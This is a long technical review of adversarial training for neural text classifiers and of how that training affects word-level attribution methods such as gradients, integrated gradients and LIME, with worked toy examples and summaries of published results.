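# Adversarial training of text classifiers and its effect on explanations of their predictions

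## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and word-level explanations

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Neural classifiers are accurate, but small changes of wording that preserve the meaning can change their predictions. Adversarial training aims to make models robust to such changes. A search procedure alters each training input in the way that most increases the model's error, and the model learns to classify the altered input correctly. Some researchers have since asked whether this training also affects explanations, meaning scores for how much each word contributed to a prediction. A model that no longer reacts to trivial rewording may base its predictions on more relevant words, and explanations of those predictions may become more stable or more accurate.

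### From words to a label

Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, described recurrent and convolutional networks as the dominant approach to many language tasks. Transformers, networks built from layers of attention, have since replaced both in most uses. The older designs still matter here because many experiments on adversarial training and explanations used them, and because they are small enough that one can often trace a label to particular words.

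Both designs start from word embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a model uses to represent words. Given the review "slow plot but superb acting", which most people would call positive, the model looks up five vectors, one for each word, and works only with those from then on.

A convolutional classifier slides filters over short windows of words. Each filter has one weight for every entry in the word vectors in its window. The window's score is the weighted sum of those entries, passed through a simple non-linear function. A three-word filter gives "slow plot but superb acting" three scores, for "slow plot but", "plot but superb" and "but superb acting". Max-pooling then keeps only the highest score, so each filter produces one number however long the text is. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used 100 filters for each of three window lengths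 (three, four and five words), which makes 300 numbers per text. A final layer turns these into a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the class scores into probabilities. With pre-trained embeddings fine-tuned during training, this model with one convolutional layer reached 87.2% accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

Max-pooling makes such a model fairly easy to inspect. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, point out that a window which no filter selects has no influence on the decision. Many of the selected windows are there only because nothing else in the text scored higher. On a set of short film reviews, they discarded about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. They also split each window's score into one part per word. In a model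 of product reviews, one filter gave "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42, with parts of 2.3, 4.32 and 2.8 for the three words. Replacing "surprisingly" with "not" changed the middle word's part to −3.4 and brought the total down to 1.7, so this filter both detects praise and screens out its negation.

A recurrent classifier processes the words in order, updating a hidden state, which is a vector that summarises the text so far. It computes each new state from the current word's embedding and the previous state. The usual version is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which adjustable gates control how much of the old summary to keep, how much of the new word to add and how much to pass on. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, mostly predicted the label from the output at the last word. *Mixture of Expert/Imitator Networks* (2018) describes a classifier with one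 more layer between the last state and the class scores. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) uses a common variant that runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards, joins their states at every word and applies max-pooling over the whole text.

In the plain forward LSTM, "slow" can affect the label only through the four updates that follow it, and each update mixes it with other words, so the output can't be split neatly into per-word parts as a convolutional filter's can. Long texts also make LSTMs hard to train. On IMDB film reviews, which average 241 words, Dai and Le got an error rate of 13.5% with a carefully tuned LSTM and 7.24% when they first trained the network to reproduce its input text.

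### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err without changing the input's correct label. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model F that classifies x correctly but gives a different label to x plus a perturbation whose size is below a threshold. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) reprints an example from Alzantot and colleagues (2018), in which a classifier rated a scathing film review as negative with 78.0% confidence. Five word swaps, including replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", changed the rating to positive with 59.8% confidence.

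The work on convolutional filters hints at one source of the weakness. For each filter, Jacovi and colleagues compared the highest-scoring three-word phrase in real reviews with the highest-scoring phrase that any words could form. One filter's best real phrase, "still working perfect", scored 6.42, while the nonsense phrase "saves delight invaluable" would score 9.0. Across that model's filters, the best real phrases scored about 30% below the best possible ones. Training had never covered the top of the range, and the researchers suggested that an attacker could reach it by inserting odd phrases, though they did not test this.

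Adversarial training treats the problem as a contest between two optimisations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it like this:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes δ that the training adversary may make. For images, S usually contains every change that alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε (epsilon), the perturbation size.

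The inner step, the maximum, holds the model fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The fastest method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. It then takes a single step, moving every input number up or down by ε according to the gradient's sign. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and pulls the input back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. The outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered input, as in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues trained on altered inputs instead of the originals, whereas experiments on text usually train on both.

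If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed change can fool the model. This guarantee depends on the inner search finding the worst case, which it could miss. The evidence that the search works comes from experiments on images. The researchers restarted projected gradient descent 100,000 times from random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best model for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and their model for small colour photographs kept 46%.

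Adversarial training is hard to apply to text because its inner step assumes that inputs can change by small amounts, and words are discrete. A gradient step from the vector for "superb" almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Researchers have either let the adversary change the embeddings anyway, accepting that the altered input is no longer a text, or restricted it to lists of substitute words, which turns a smooth optimisation into a search.

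The other difficulty is that a small change to a text can change its correct label. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel changes by one brightness level. In the example review, replacing "superb" with "excellent" keeps the label, but replacing it with "dreadful" probably reverses it, even though each replacement changes only one word. Wang and colleagues object for this reason to measuring distance by the number of changed words. Distance between embeddings is also unreliable. Kim found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in a widely used set of pre-trained embeddings was "good", presumably because the two words occur in the same positions in sentences. After he fine-tuned the embeddings on sentiment labels, the nearest neighbour was "terrible".

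Suppose that S allows "dreadful" to replace "superb". The inner step will probably select this substitution because it raises the loss so much, and the outer step will then train the model to classify "slow plot but dreadful acting" as a positive review. The model would learn to ignore the word that determines the review's sentiment. The effect of adversarial training on a text classifier's use of words therefore depends heavily on how the experimenters defined S.

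### How attribution methods score words

An attribution is a score for each word that says how much it contributed to a prediction. The experiments repeatedly use four attribution methods, which can disagree even about a model whose workings are completely known. For example, a classifier might add 2 points for "superb", add 1 for "acting", subtract 0.5 for "slow", and ignore "plot" and "but". Its positive score is the total, with totals below 0 raised to 0 and totals above 1 lowered to 1. The example review totals 2.5, so its score is 1.

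| Word | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME (equal weights) | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| acting | 0 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0 |
| slow | 0 | −0.2 | −0.125 | 0 |
| plot, but | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient measures how much the class score would change if a word's embedding moved slightly. To get one number per word, researchers take either the length of the gradient vector, which is unsigned, or its dot product with the embedding, which is signed. In the imagined classifier, the total is far above the cut-off, so a slight change to any word leaves the class score unchanged and every word's score is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raise this as the main objection to gradients, because a function can be flat at the input even though the input has changed the output a lot. Max-pooling in a convolutional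 classifier has a similar effect, because a word that appears only in unselected windows has a gradient of zero.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input x′ to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the blank input is a row of all-zero embeddings, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of its vector's entries. In the example, all five words' embeddings are scaled up from zero together as α goes from 0 to 1. The total reaches the cut-off when α is 0.4. The gradients are 2, 1 and −0.5 before that point and zero after it, so the scores are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. They sum to 1, the difference between the outputs for the real and the blank input. This property, called completeness, always holds for the exact integral. In practice, a sum approximates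 the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

They also prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the one that uses a straight path always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that each such proof fixes the family of methods and the path in advance. Users must also choose the blank input, since a row of zeros is not a text that anyone could write. Still, the method showed that a convolutional classifier of Kim's design, which sorted questions by the type of answer they seek, used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

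LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains predictions without using gradients. It creates many copies of a text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. The linear model's weights are the attributions. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and a limit on the number of words keeps the explanation readable. The example has only 32 possible copies, including the full text and the empty one. The weights in the table come from a linear fit with a constant term over all 32, each counted equally. LIME's weights would differ because it counts closer copies more.

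Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear model that fits well if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the text. Sampling is another weakness for longer texts, which have too many altered copies to run them all through the classifier. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty in LIME's output. Some instability in an explanation can therefore come from the explainer, even when the classifier hasn't changed.

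Word deletion removes one word at a time and records the change in the classifier's output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) measures the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which can also expose words whose removal improves the answer. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) averages the relative change over a whole corpus. The table uses the plain drop in score. Removing "superb" leaves a total of 0.5, so the score falls from 1 to 0.5. Removing "acting" leaves a total of 1.5, so the score stays at 1 and "acting" gets a value of 0. Yet when "superb" is already absent, "acting" raises the score from 0 to 0.5. Deletion therefore misses a word's contribution when the other words are enough to keep the score the same. It also runs the classifier on fragments such as "slow plot but acting", which look unlike anything in its training data.

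The attention weights in some recurrent classifiers can also serve as word scores, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that these weights leave out any influence a word has through the recurrent state.

A second imagined classifier gives "superb" 0.8, "acting" 0.4 and "slow" −0.2. The review's total is exactly 1, so it never rises above the cut-off. This classifier weighs the words in the same proportions as the first, and integrated gradients returns the same scores as before. The plain gradient, taken just below the cut-off, changes from zero for every word to 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. If training had turned the first classifier into the second, a researcher using only plain gradients would report a large change in the explanation, while one using only integrated gradients would report none.

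### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that adversarial training "improves explanations" can mean several things. It can mean that the model itself has changed and uses different words, which one can test by changing words and watching the output. It can also mean that the explanations are more faithful, so they better reflect what the model actually computes, or more plausible, so they agree better with the reasons a person would give. Or it can mean that they are more consistent, so the attributions for a text and its adversarially altered copy are more similar. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* that Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 for keeping faithfulness and plausibility explicitly apart.

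Suppose a person marks "superb" as the reason the example is positive, and the altered copy reads "slow plot but excellent acting". A poor classifier might call the review positive only because it contains "plot", a word that happened to be common in the positive reviews of its training data. After retraining, it might rely only on "but". An explainer that correctly names "plot" before retraining and "but" afterwards is faithful both times and implausible both times. Each time, it also gives the same answer for the original and the copy, since neither word changed. Retraining has changed which word the model uses, but not whether the explanations are faithful, plausible or the same for both versions of the review.

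The explainer can also change while the classifier stays the same, still depending on "plot". If the explainer switches from crediting "but" to crediting "plot", it becomes faithful without becoming more plausible. If it instead switches to crediting whichever word appears on a fixed list of praise, it will pick "superb" in the original and "excellent" in the copy. A reader would find that much more convincing, but it would still be wrong about the classifier.

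An explanation that seems implausible to people can be useful because it can expose a fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject; 99% of the training messages that contained it belonged to the atheism class. An explanation closer to human reasons would have hidden this fault. But an odd explanation does not prove that the model is at fault, because the attribution method may be at fault instead. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that would distinguish the two, so they turned to axioms.

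Consistency is the property people most readily mistake for faithfulness. Two classifiers might both label a review positive because of the word "superb". When "excellent" replaces "superb" in an altered copy, both still predict positive, but the first relies on "excellent" while the second, which saw that word too rarely in training to use it, relies on "acting". A perfectly faithful explainer would give matching attributions across the two versions for the first classifier and different ones for the second. The second classifier gives the same answer for a different reason, so making its explanations agree would make them false.

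Yin and colleagues instead count consistency, which they call stability, as one form of faithfulness. They argue that a faithful explanation method should not rank words very differently in two texts that the model treats as similar. To test this, they replace up to a fixed number of words in a text with synonyms, keeping the model's score nearly the same, and search for the copy that changes the word ranking most. They then report the rank correlation between the original ranking and the new one. However, the model may reach nearly the same score in a different way, and the researchers concede that a low correlation could come from either the model or the explanation method.

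Their measurements show that a method can score well on stability and poorly on faithfulness, or the reverse. On a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST-2, they compared stability with comprehensiveness, a common faithfulness score based on how far the model's output falls when the top-ranked words are removed. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness of all the methods, 0.609, but its stability, 0.563, was the lowest apart from random scoring. Scoring words by the length of the plain gradient gave a stability of 0.860 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.196, barely above the 0.162 of random scoring. Integrated gradients did fairly well on both, with a stability of 0.767 and a comprehensiveness of 0.606. These figures do not establish which method is most faithful, because comprehensiveness also relies on broken sentences. Still, they suggest that if gradient explanations become more consistent after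 adversarial training, they may not have become more faithful.

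## Why robust training was expected to change explanations: linear models and images

The idea that robust training might improve explanations came from work on images. A saliency map shows, for each pixel, the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. For ordinary networks, these maps look mostly like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with noticing that adversarially trained networks give clearer maps, which show structures from the image. Nobody had designed the training to do this. Linear classifiers give the simplest explanation of how it could happen, because the worst perturbation of their input has an exact formula.

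### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear sentiment classifier gives each word i in its vocabulary a weight w_i. The input x_i is 1 if a review contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier adds up the weights of the words present, plus a constant b, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. The label y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, so the margin, m = y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls as the margin grows, so the perturbation that raises the loss most is the one that lowers the margin most.

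If every coordinate may change by up to ε, the worst perturbation shifts each x_i by the full ε in the harmful direction, which is −y·sign(w_i). Each shift lowers the margin by ε|w_i|, so together they lower it by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the worst one runs straight against the weight vector. It lowers the margin by ε times the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. The two adversarial losses are therefore:

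$$\log\left(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\left(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_2)}\right)$$

The two norms affect small weights differently. Under the coordinate bound, cutting any weight by 0.01 recovers 0.01ε of margin, however small the weight already is. Training therefore sets a word's weight to zero if the word contributes less than this. Under the L2 bound, the margin recovered is proportional to the weight itself, so it shrinks as the weight approaches zero, and weak words keep small weights.

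Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that every weight starts at zero. "Great" occurs in 20% of positive and 4% of negative reviews, while "plot" occurs in 11% and 9%. The mean signed value of a word is the average of y·x_i over all reviews, which is (0.20 − 0.04)/2 = 0.08 for "great" and (0.11 − 0.09)/2 = 0.01 for "plot". At zero weights the loss has the same slope for every review, so the pull on each weight is proportional to the word's mean signed value minus any reduction by the adversary. The table gives this net pull just after the weights leave zero, omitting a factor of one half common to all entries.

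| Training | "great" | "plot" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Coordinate bound, ε = 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 (any weight shrinks back) |
| L2 bound, ε = 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.006 |

Only the coordinate bound changes the ratio between the two words' weights. The L2 bound slows the growth of both weights but keeps their ratio at eight to one. If the two words also occur independently within each class, the final weights can be calculated. For a classifier that uses only these words and a constant, they are 1.79 and 0.22 after ordinary training, and about 1.04 and 0 after training with the coordinate bound.

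Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, prove a more general result about single training steps. It covers any convex loss that falls as the margin grows, and any group of features that is independent of the rest once the label is known. If all the group's weights are exactly zero, the average step follows the mean signed values with nothing subtracted, because the adversary has no sign to work against. Once some weight is non-zero, the group's weights change on average by at most

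$$\bar{g}\,(a-\varepsilon)$$

where a is the group's average mean signed value, counted as negative where a weight has the wrong sign, and ḡ is the average slope of the loss. In practice "plot" would therefore take a tiny first step upwards, shrink back and hover around zero. The slope also makes this pressure different from ordinary L1 regularisation, which charges a fixed price for every unit of weight. As a model becomes confident about most of its training examples, the slope of the loss falls and the adversarial pressure fades with it.

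A linear model's explanations depend on its weights, because integrated gradients credits each word in proportion to its contribution to the change in output. In a review that contains both words, "plot" gets 11% of the credit after ordinary training and none after training with the coordinate bound. The second explanation is shorter because the model no longer uses "plot".

Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for these linear models, the adversarial loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on unstable attributions. The penalty measures instability only as the sum of the absolute integrated-gradients scores for the change in loss between an input and its worst altered copy. It doesn't compare an explanation of the original with an explanation of the copy. In a linear model, those two explanations could hardly differ on which words matter, because the model applies the same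 weights to every text.

Their experiments use the Gini index to measure how concentrated attributions are. The index is 0 when all features receive equal attribution and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. On Spambase, a table that describes emails mostly by how often certain words occur, adversarial training of a logistic regression raised the index by 0.17. L1 regularisation raised it by 0.15 and reduced accuracy less. In convolutional image classifiers, adversarial training raised the index much more than L1 regularisation did, by 0.06 compared with 0.004 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and by 0.081 compared with 0.022 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Something other than sparse weights therefore seems to explain sparse attributions in deep networks.

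### In networks, the gradient replaces the weights

For a small enough perturbation, a network's loss is close to linear around any given input. The change in loss is then roughly the dot product of the perturbation and the loss gradient, and the argument about weights carries over to gradients:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

With an L2 bound, the L2 norm of the gradient replaces the L1 norm. To first order, then, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the input gradient. Gradient explanations calculate their scores from much the same quantity, which is the main theoretical reason to expect robust training to change them.

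However, the loss gradient differs from the gradient of the class score. With two classes, the loss gradient is the score gradient multiplied by the slope of the loss. A network can therefore lower the penalty either by depending less on its input or by becoming more confident, which reduces the slope without changing the score gradient. The approximation also gets worse as ε grows, because the network may be nonlinear within the allowed range.

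Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer. They let the number of neurons and training examples grow while ε and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, shrink towards zero. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. If several classifiers achieve it, they approach one that minimises the average norm of the input gradient plus a measure of the function's complexity. For a coordinate bound, the norm is again L1. The proof covers only a close variant of adversarial training, and it requires weight decay to shrink at the same rate as ε.

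The experiments also tested networks that the proof doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, even a small ε lowered the L1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of near-zero entries, with little loss of accuracy. Training with an L2 bound on CIFAR-10 didn't make the gradients sparser, which fits the linear account.

Lunk and colleagues point out that the penalty favours gradients that are entirely zero for many inputs, and sparse only for inputs near the decision boundary. A zero gradient produces a blank saliency map, which is concise but doesn't explain anything. Plain gradients failed in the same way on the imagined classifier whose total was far above its cut-off. Lunk and colleagues leave the effect on integrated gradients to future work.

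On text, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, tried a gradient penalty on a convolutional sentiment classifier of Kim's design. They trained it to minimise

$$L+\lambda\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right\|_2$$

where h is the list of 384 numbers left after max-pooling and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They considered penalising sensitivity to the words themselves but put this off because words are discrete.

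To test robustness, they replaced randomly chosen words in the test data with a placeholder symbol. When each word had a 30% chance of being replaced, accuracy on customer reviews was 77.9% for the ordinary model and 79.6% with the penalty at λ = 0.1. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reached 79.3% at its best setting. On film reviews, accuracy was 76.5% for the ordinary model, 77.0% with the penalty (at two settings of λ) and 76.8% with dropout. The clearest gain came when they trained on film reviews and tested on customer reviews, where the penalty raised accuracy from 67.5% to 72.0%, although dropout alone reached 71.6%. Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews, from 80.5% to 79.3% at λ = 1.

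These improvements against random noise are modest, and Li and colleagues ran no attacks and examined no explanations. Their penalty also gives little reason to expect different explanations, because it acts after pooling. Doubling every filter's weights and constants and halving the final layer's weights would halve the penalty without changing any prediction or any word's gradient. The network can therefore reduce the penalty without changing how it uses any word.

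### Saliency maps that resemble the image

Etmann and colleagues wanted to know why robust networks' maps look clearer to people. They measure how closely a map matches its image with a quantity they call alignment:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}$$

Here Ψ is the score of the predicted class. The numerator sums each pixel's value times its gradient, the same signed score that researchers use for words. For a linear two-class model without a constant term, the gradient is the weight vector, and α is exactly the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Robustness and alignment are therefore equal. With a constant term, they can differ by up to the term's size divided by the length of the weight vector. In a deep network, the difference also depends on the constants in every layer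 and on the gradient of the closest competing class, which leaves only upper bounds on robustness in terms of alignment.

The researchers varied the networks' robustness by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, rather than by adversarial training. Their results are therefore more direct evidence about the gradient-penalty approximation than about adversarial training itself. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

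The link was much weaker for individual images. Within a single MNIST model, images on which the model was more robust had better-aligned maps, but within a single ImageNet model there was no visible correlation. You can therefore infer something about an ImageNet classifier's maps on average from its overall robustness, but its robustness on one photograph is almost no help in predicting the map for that photograph. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to non-linearity, since a classifier accurate on ImageNet has to be far from linear.

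They also warn against treating alignment as interpretability. The black background of an MNIST digit has pixel values of zero, so marking an empty area as important adds nothing to the numerator, even when the map is correct. Alignment is therefore closer to a measure of plausibility (how much the map looks like the image) than of faithfulness (how well it reflects what the network computes).

### How many features must stay fixed

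A formal explanation, which doesn't use gradients, is a set of features that guarantees the prediction. As long as those features keep their values, no allowed change to the others can alter the label. Software for verifying neural networks proves the guarantee. The set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee, though a different set might be smaller.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared such sets for an ordinary and an adversarially trained MNIST classifier. Both were small networks with two hidden layers of ten units, and their test accuracy was similar, at 93.8% and 92.9%. Pixels outside a set could change by up to 5%. For correctly classified, unaltered images, the sets averaged 177 of the 784 pixels for the ordinary model and 128 for the adversarially trained model.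 For correctly classified images that an attack had altered, the averages were 466 and 299.

These averages leave out images for which no pixel needs to stay fixed. Such images made up 4% of the unaltered, correctly classified images for the ordinary model and 52.3% for the robust one. The robust model's average of 128 pixels therefore covers only the less robust half of its images. Counting the omitted images as needing zero pixels would widen the gap, to roughly 170 pixels for the ordinary model and 61 for the robust one.

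Wu and colleagues take the smaller sets as a sign that the robust model has learned which pixels carry the key information. That may be right, but set size is close to being a measure of robustness itself. In a linear model, fixing a set of pixels guarantees the prediction exactly when the margin is larger than ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the other pixels. Adversarial training with a bound on the change to each pixel increases the margin relative to those same weights, so fewer pixels would need to stay fixed even if the model still used all of them.

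The equivalent for text is what La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, call a robust explanation, a minimal set of a text's words that keeps the prediction the same however the other words vary within an allowed range. Wu and colleagues describe the method as mostly letting each word change to one of a fixed number of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. For "slow plot but superb acting", the set might contain only "superb", if no combination of neighbours for the other four words could make the classifier call the review negative.

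With text, a smaller minimal set doesn't always mean a better classifier. Kim found "good" among the embedding neighbours of "bad". If a classifier uses "bad" correctly, its explanation has to include that word. If robust training made the classifier insensitive to swapping the two words, the minimal set would shrink because the classifier had become worse.

### What fails to carry over to words

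Perturbing word embeddings, as in work on recurrent classifiers, allows small continuous changes to text, but a word then no longer corresponds to a single coordinate. With 300 coordinates per word, a bound on each coordinate can make many gradient entries zero without making any word's score zero, because the score is the length of the word's gradient, which is zero only if all 300 entries are. A separate L2 bound on the change to each word's vector would be better for making whole words' scores zero. To first order, it adds ε times the sum of the words' gradient lengths to the loss, which acts like an L1 norm over whole words. A single L2 bound on the entire text only shrinks the gradient, like the L2 bound in the worked example.

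The image results also depend on properties that text lacks. Lunk and colleagues assume that the data fill a continuous region of the input space, whereas texts built from a finite vocabulary occupy isolated points in it. A saliency map for an image can look like a dog, but the entries of a word vector have no appearance, so a reader of text would recognise nothing in the map even if alignment were high.

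The linear account changes more fundamentally when the adversary makes real edits. In the worked example, a perturbation of 0.03 lowers a review's value for "great" from 1 to 0.97, which no real edit can do. Deleting the word removes its entire weight from the total. If the adversary may delete one word per review, it picks the one that most supports the correct label, so training penalises reliance on "great" but not on "plot". This tends to spread weight over more words, the opposite of the sparse solution.

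Synonym swaps have a different effect. Suppose "superb" has a weight of 2.0 and "excellent" a weight of 1.2. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" lowers the margin of a positive review by 0.8. Training can prevent this drop by making the two weights equal, whether at 2.0 or at zero. In a linear model, training on synonym swaps should therefore give a text and its altered copy more similar attributions, but it gives no reason to expect shorter explanations. The swaps also don't directly constrain the weights of words that have no listed substitutes.

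## Perturbing word embeddings in recurrent classifiers

Because words are discrete, some adversarial training methods perturb their embeddings instead of the text itself. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) did this with an LSTM in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, and they knew of no earlier work that had used adversarial training to improve a text classifier. They wanted to lower error on unaltered text, but they also examined the word embeddings. Their findings are the earliest evidence that adversarial training changes how a text classifier represents words.

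### One training step

Their classifier reads a review with a single forward LSTM, then passes the last state through one small hidden layer to predict the label. On IMDB, the word embeddings have 256 dimensions. Like Dai and Le, they first train the LSTM and the embeddings on labelled and unlabelled text, here by predicting the next word. They use adversarial training only afterwards, when they train the network to classify.

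Each step starts by normalising the embeddings. From every vector v_k, it subtracts the mean over the vocabulary and divides by the standard deviation, coordinate by coordinate, with each word weighted by how often it occurs:

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

Normalising the embeddings fixes their overall scale, so the model can't become robust to perturbations just by enlarging its embeddings. Without normalisation, it could multiply every embedding by 10 and divide the weights applied to them by 10. Its predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of fixed length would have a tenth of its former effect.

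The next step joins the normalised vectors of all the words into one long vector s and computes the gradient of the correct label's log-probability over the whole sequence at once. The adversary then moves against that gradient by a total distance of ε:

$$r_{\mathrm{adv}}=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\qquad\text{where}\qquad g=\nabla_s \log p(y\mid s)$$

Finally, the network classifies both s and s + r_adv, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses. Training treats r_adv as a constant, so no gradient flows back through the calculation that produced it. The only new hyperparameter is the perturbation size ε.

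A toy classifier with two numbers per word and a single number as its hidden state is small enough to work through by hand. At each word, it halves the old state, then adds 0.8 times the first entry of the word's vector and 0.6 times the second. The final state z is the score, and the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the positive review "slow but superb", with ε = 0.5, the step looks like this:

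| Word | Embedding | Gradient of the score | Shift | Shifted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (−1.00, 0.00) | (0.20, 0.15) | (−0.09, −0.07) | (−1.09, −0.07) |
| but | (0.25, 0.00) | (0.40, 0.30) | (−0.17, −0.13) | (0.08, −0.13) |
| superb | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.60) | (−0.35, −0.26) | (0.65, 0.24) |

The shift lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.43 and the probability of "positive" from 0.73 to 0.61. The loss is 0.31 on the original sequence and 0.50 on the shifted one, and training lowers their sum, 0.82. Each later word halves the influence and the gradients of the words before it, so the embedding of "superb", the last word, moves furthest.

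The adversary shifts each word by a distance proportional to the length of its gradient. That length is the word's unsigned gradient attribution, so the relative sizes of the shifts match the relative scores in a plain gradient explanation. The perturbation's total length is always ε, so only its direction carries information about the classifier. Even when the classifier is almost certain of its answer and the loss gradient is tiny, the adversary rescales the gradient to length ε.

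The shifts are very small for real reviews. After normalisation, each of the 256 coordinates has a variance of one, so a typical word vector has a length of about 16, the square root of 256. Miyato and colleagues report that ε = 5 works very well on IMDB, where reviews average 239 words. If the perturbation is spread evenly across a review of that length, each word vector moves by 0.32, or 2% of its length.

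### Training without labels

The adversarial loss needs the correct label, because the perturbation aims to make that label less probable. Virtual adversarial training replaces the correct label with the model's own current output. It looks for the perturbation that changes the output distribution most and penalises the change, so it can also use unlabelled text. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise:

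$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s+r)\big]=\sum_k p(k\mid s)\log\frac{p(k\mid s)}{p(k\mid s+r)}$$

The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the perturbation r is zero, so its gradient there is also zero and can't give the direction of the worst perturbation. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses second derivatives instead. For small r, the divergence is about ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at r = 0. The worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, along which the divergence curves upwards most steeply.

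Power iteration finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H. H would be enormous for a network with many inputs, but there is no need to compute it in full, because the gradient of the divergence after a tiny random step d is roughly proportional to Hd. The algorithm therefore moves the input slightly in a random direction, computes the gradient there and rescales it to length ε. The researchers were surprised to find that a single pass was enough on image benchmarks, and training took at most three times as much computation as usual.

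With two classes, one pass suffices because H equals p(1 − p) times the outer product of the score's gradient with itself, and multiplying almost any vector by such a matrix gives a multiple of that gradient. In the toy example, the virtual method would therefore shift the three words along the same line as before, in a direction set by the random start. The resulting divergence in the output is 0.035 if the shift lowers the score and 0.029 if it raises the score. The method penalises both shifts, even though raising the score makes the classifier more confident in the right answer.

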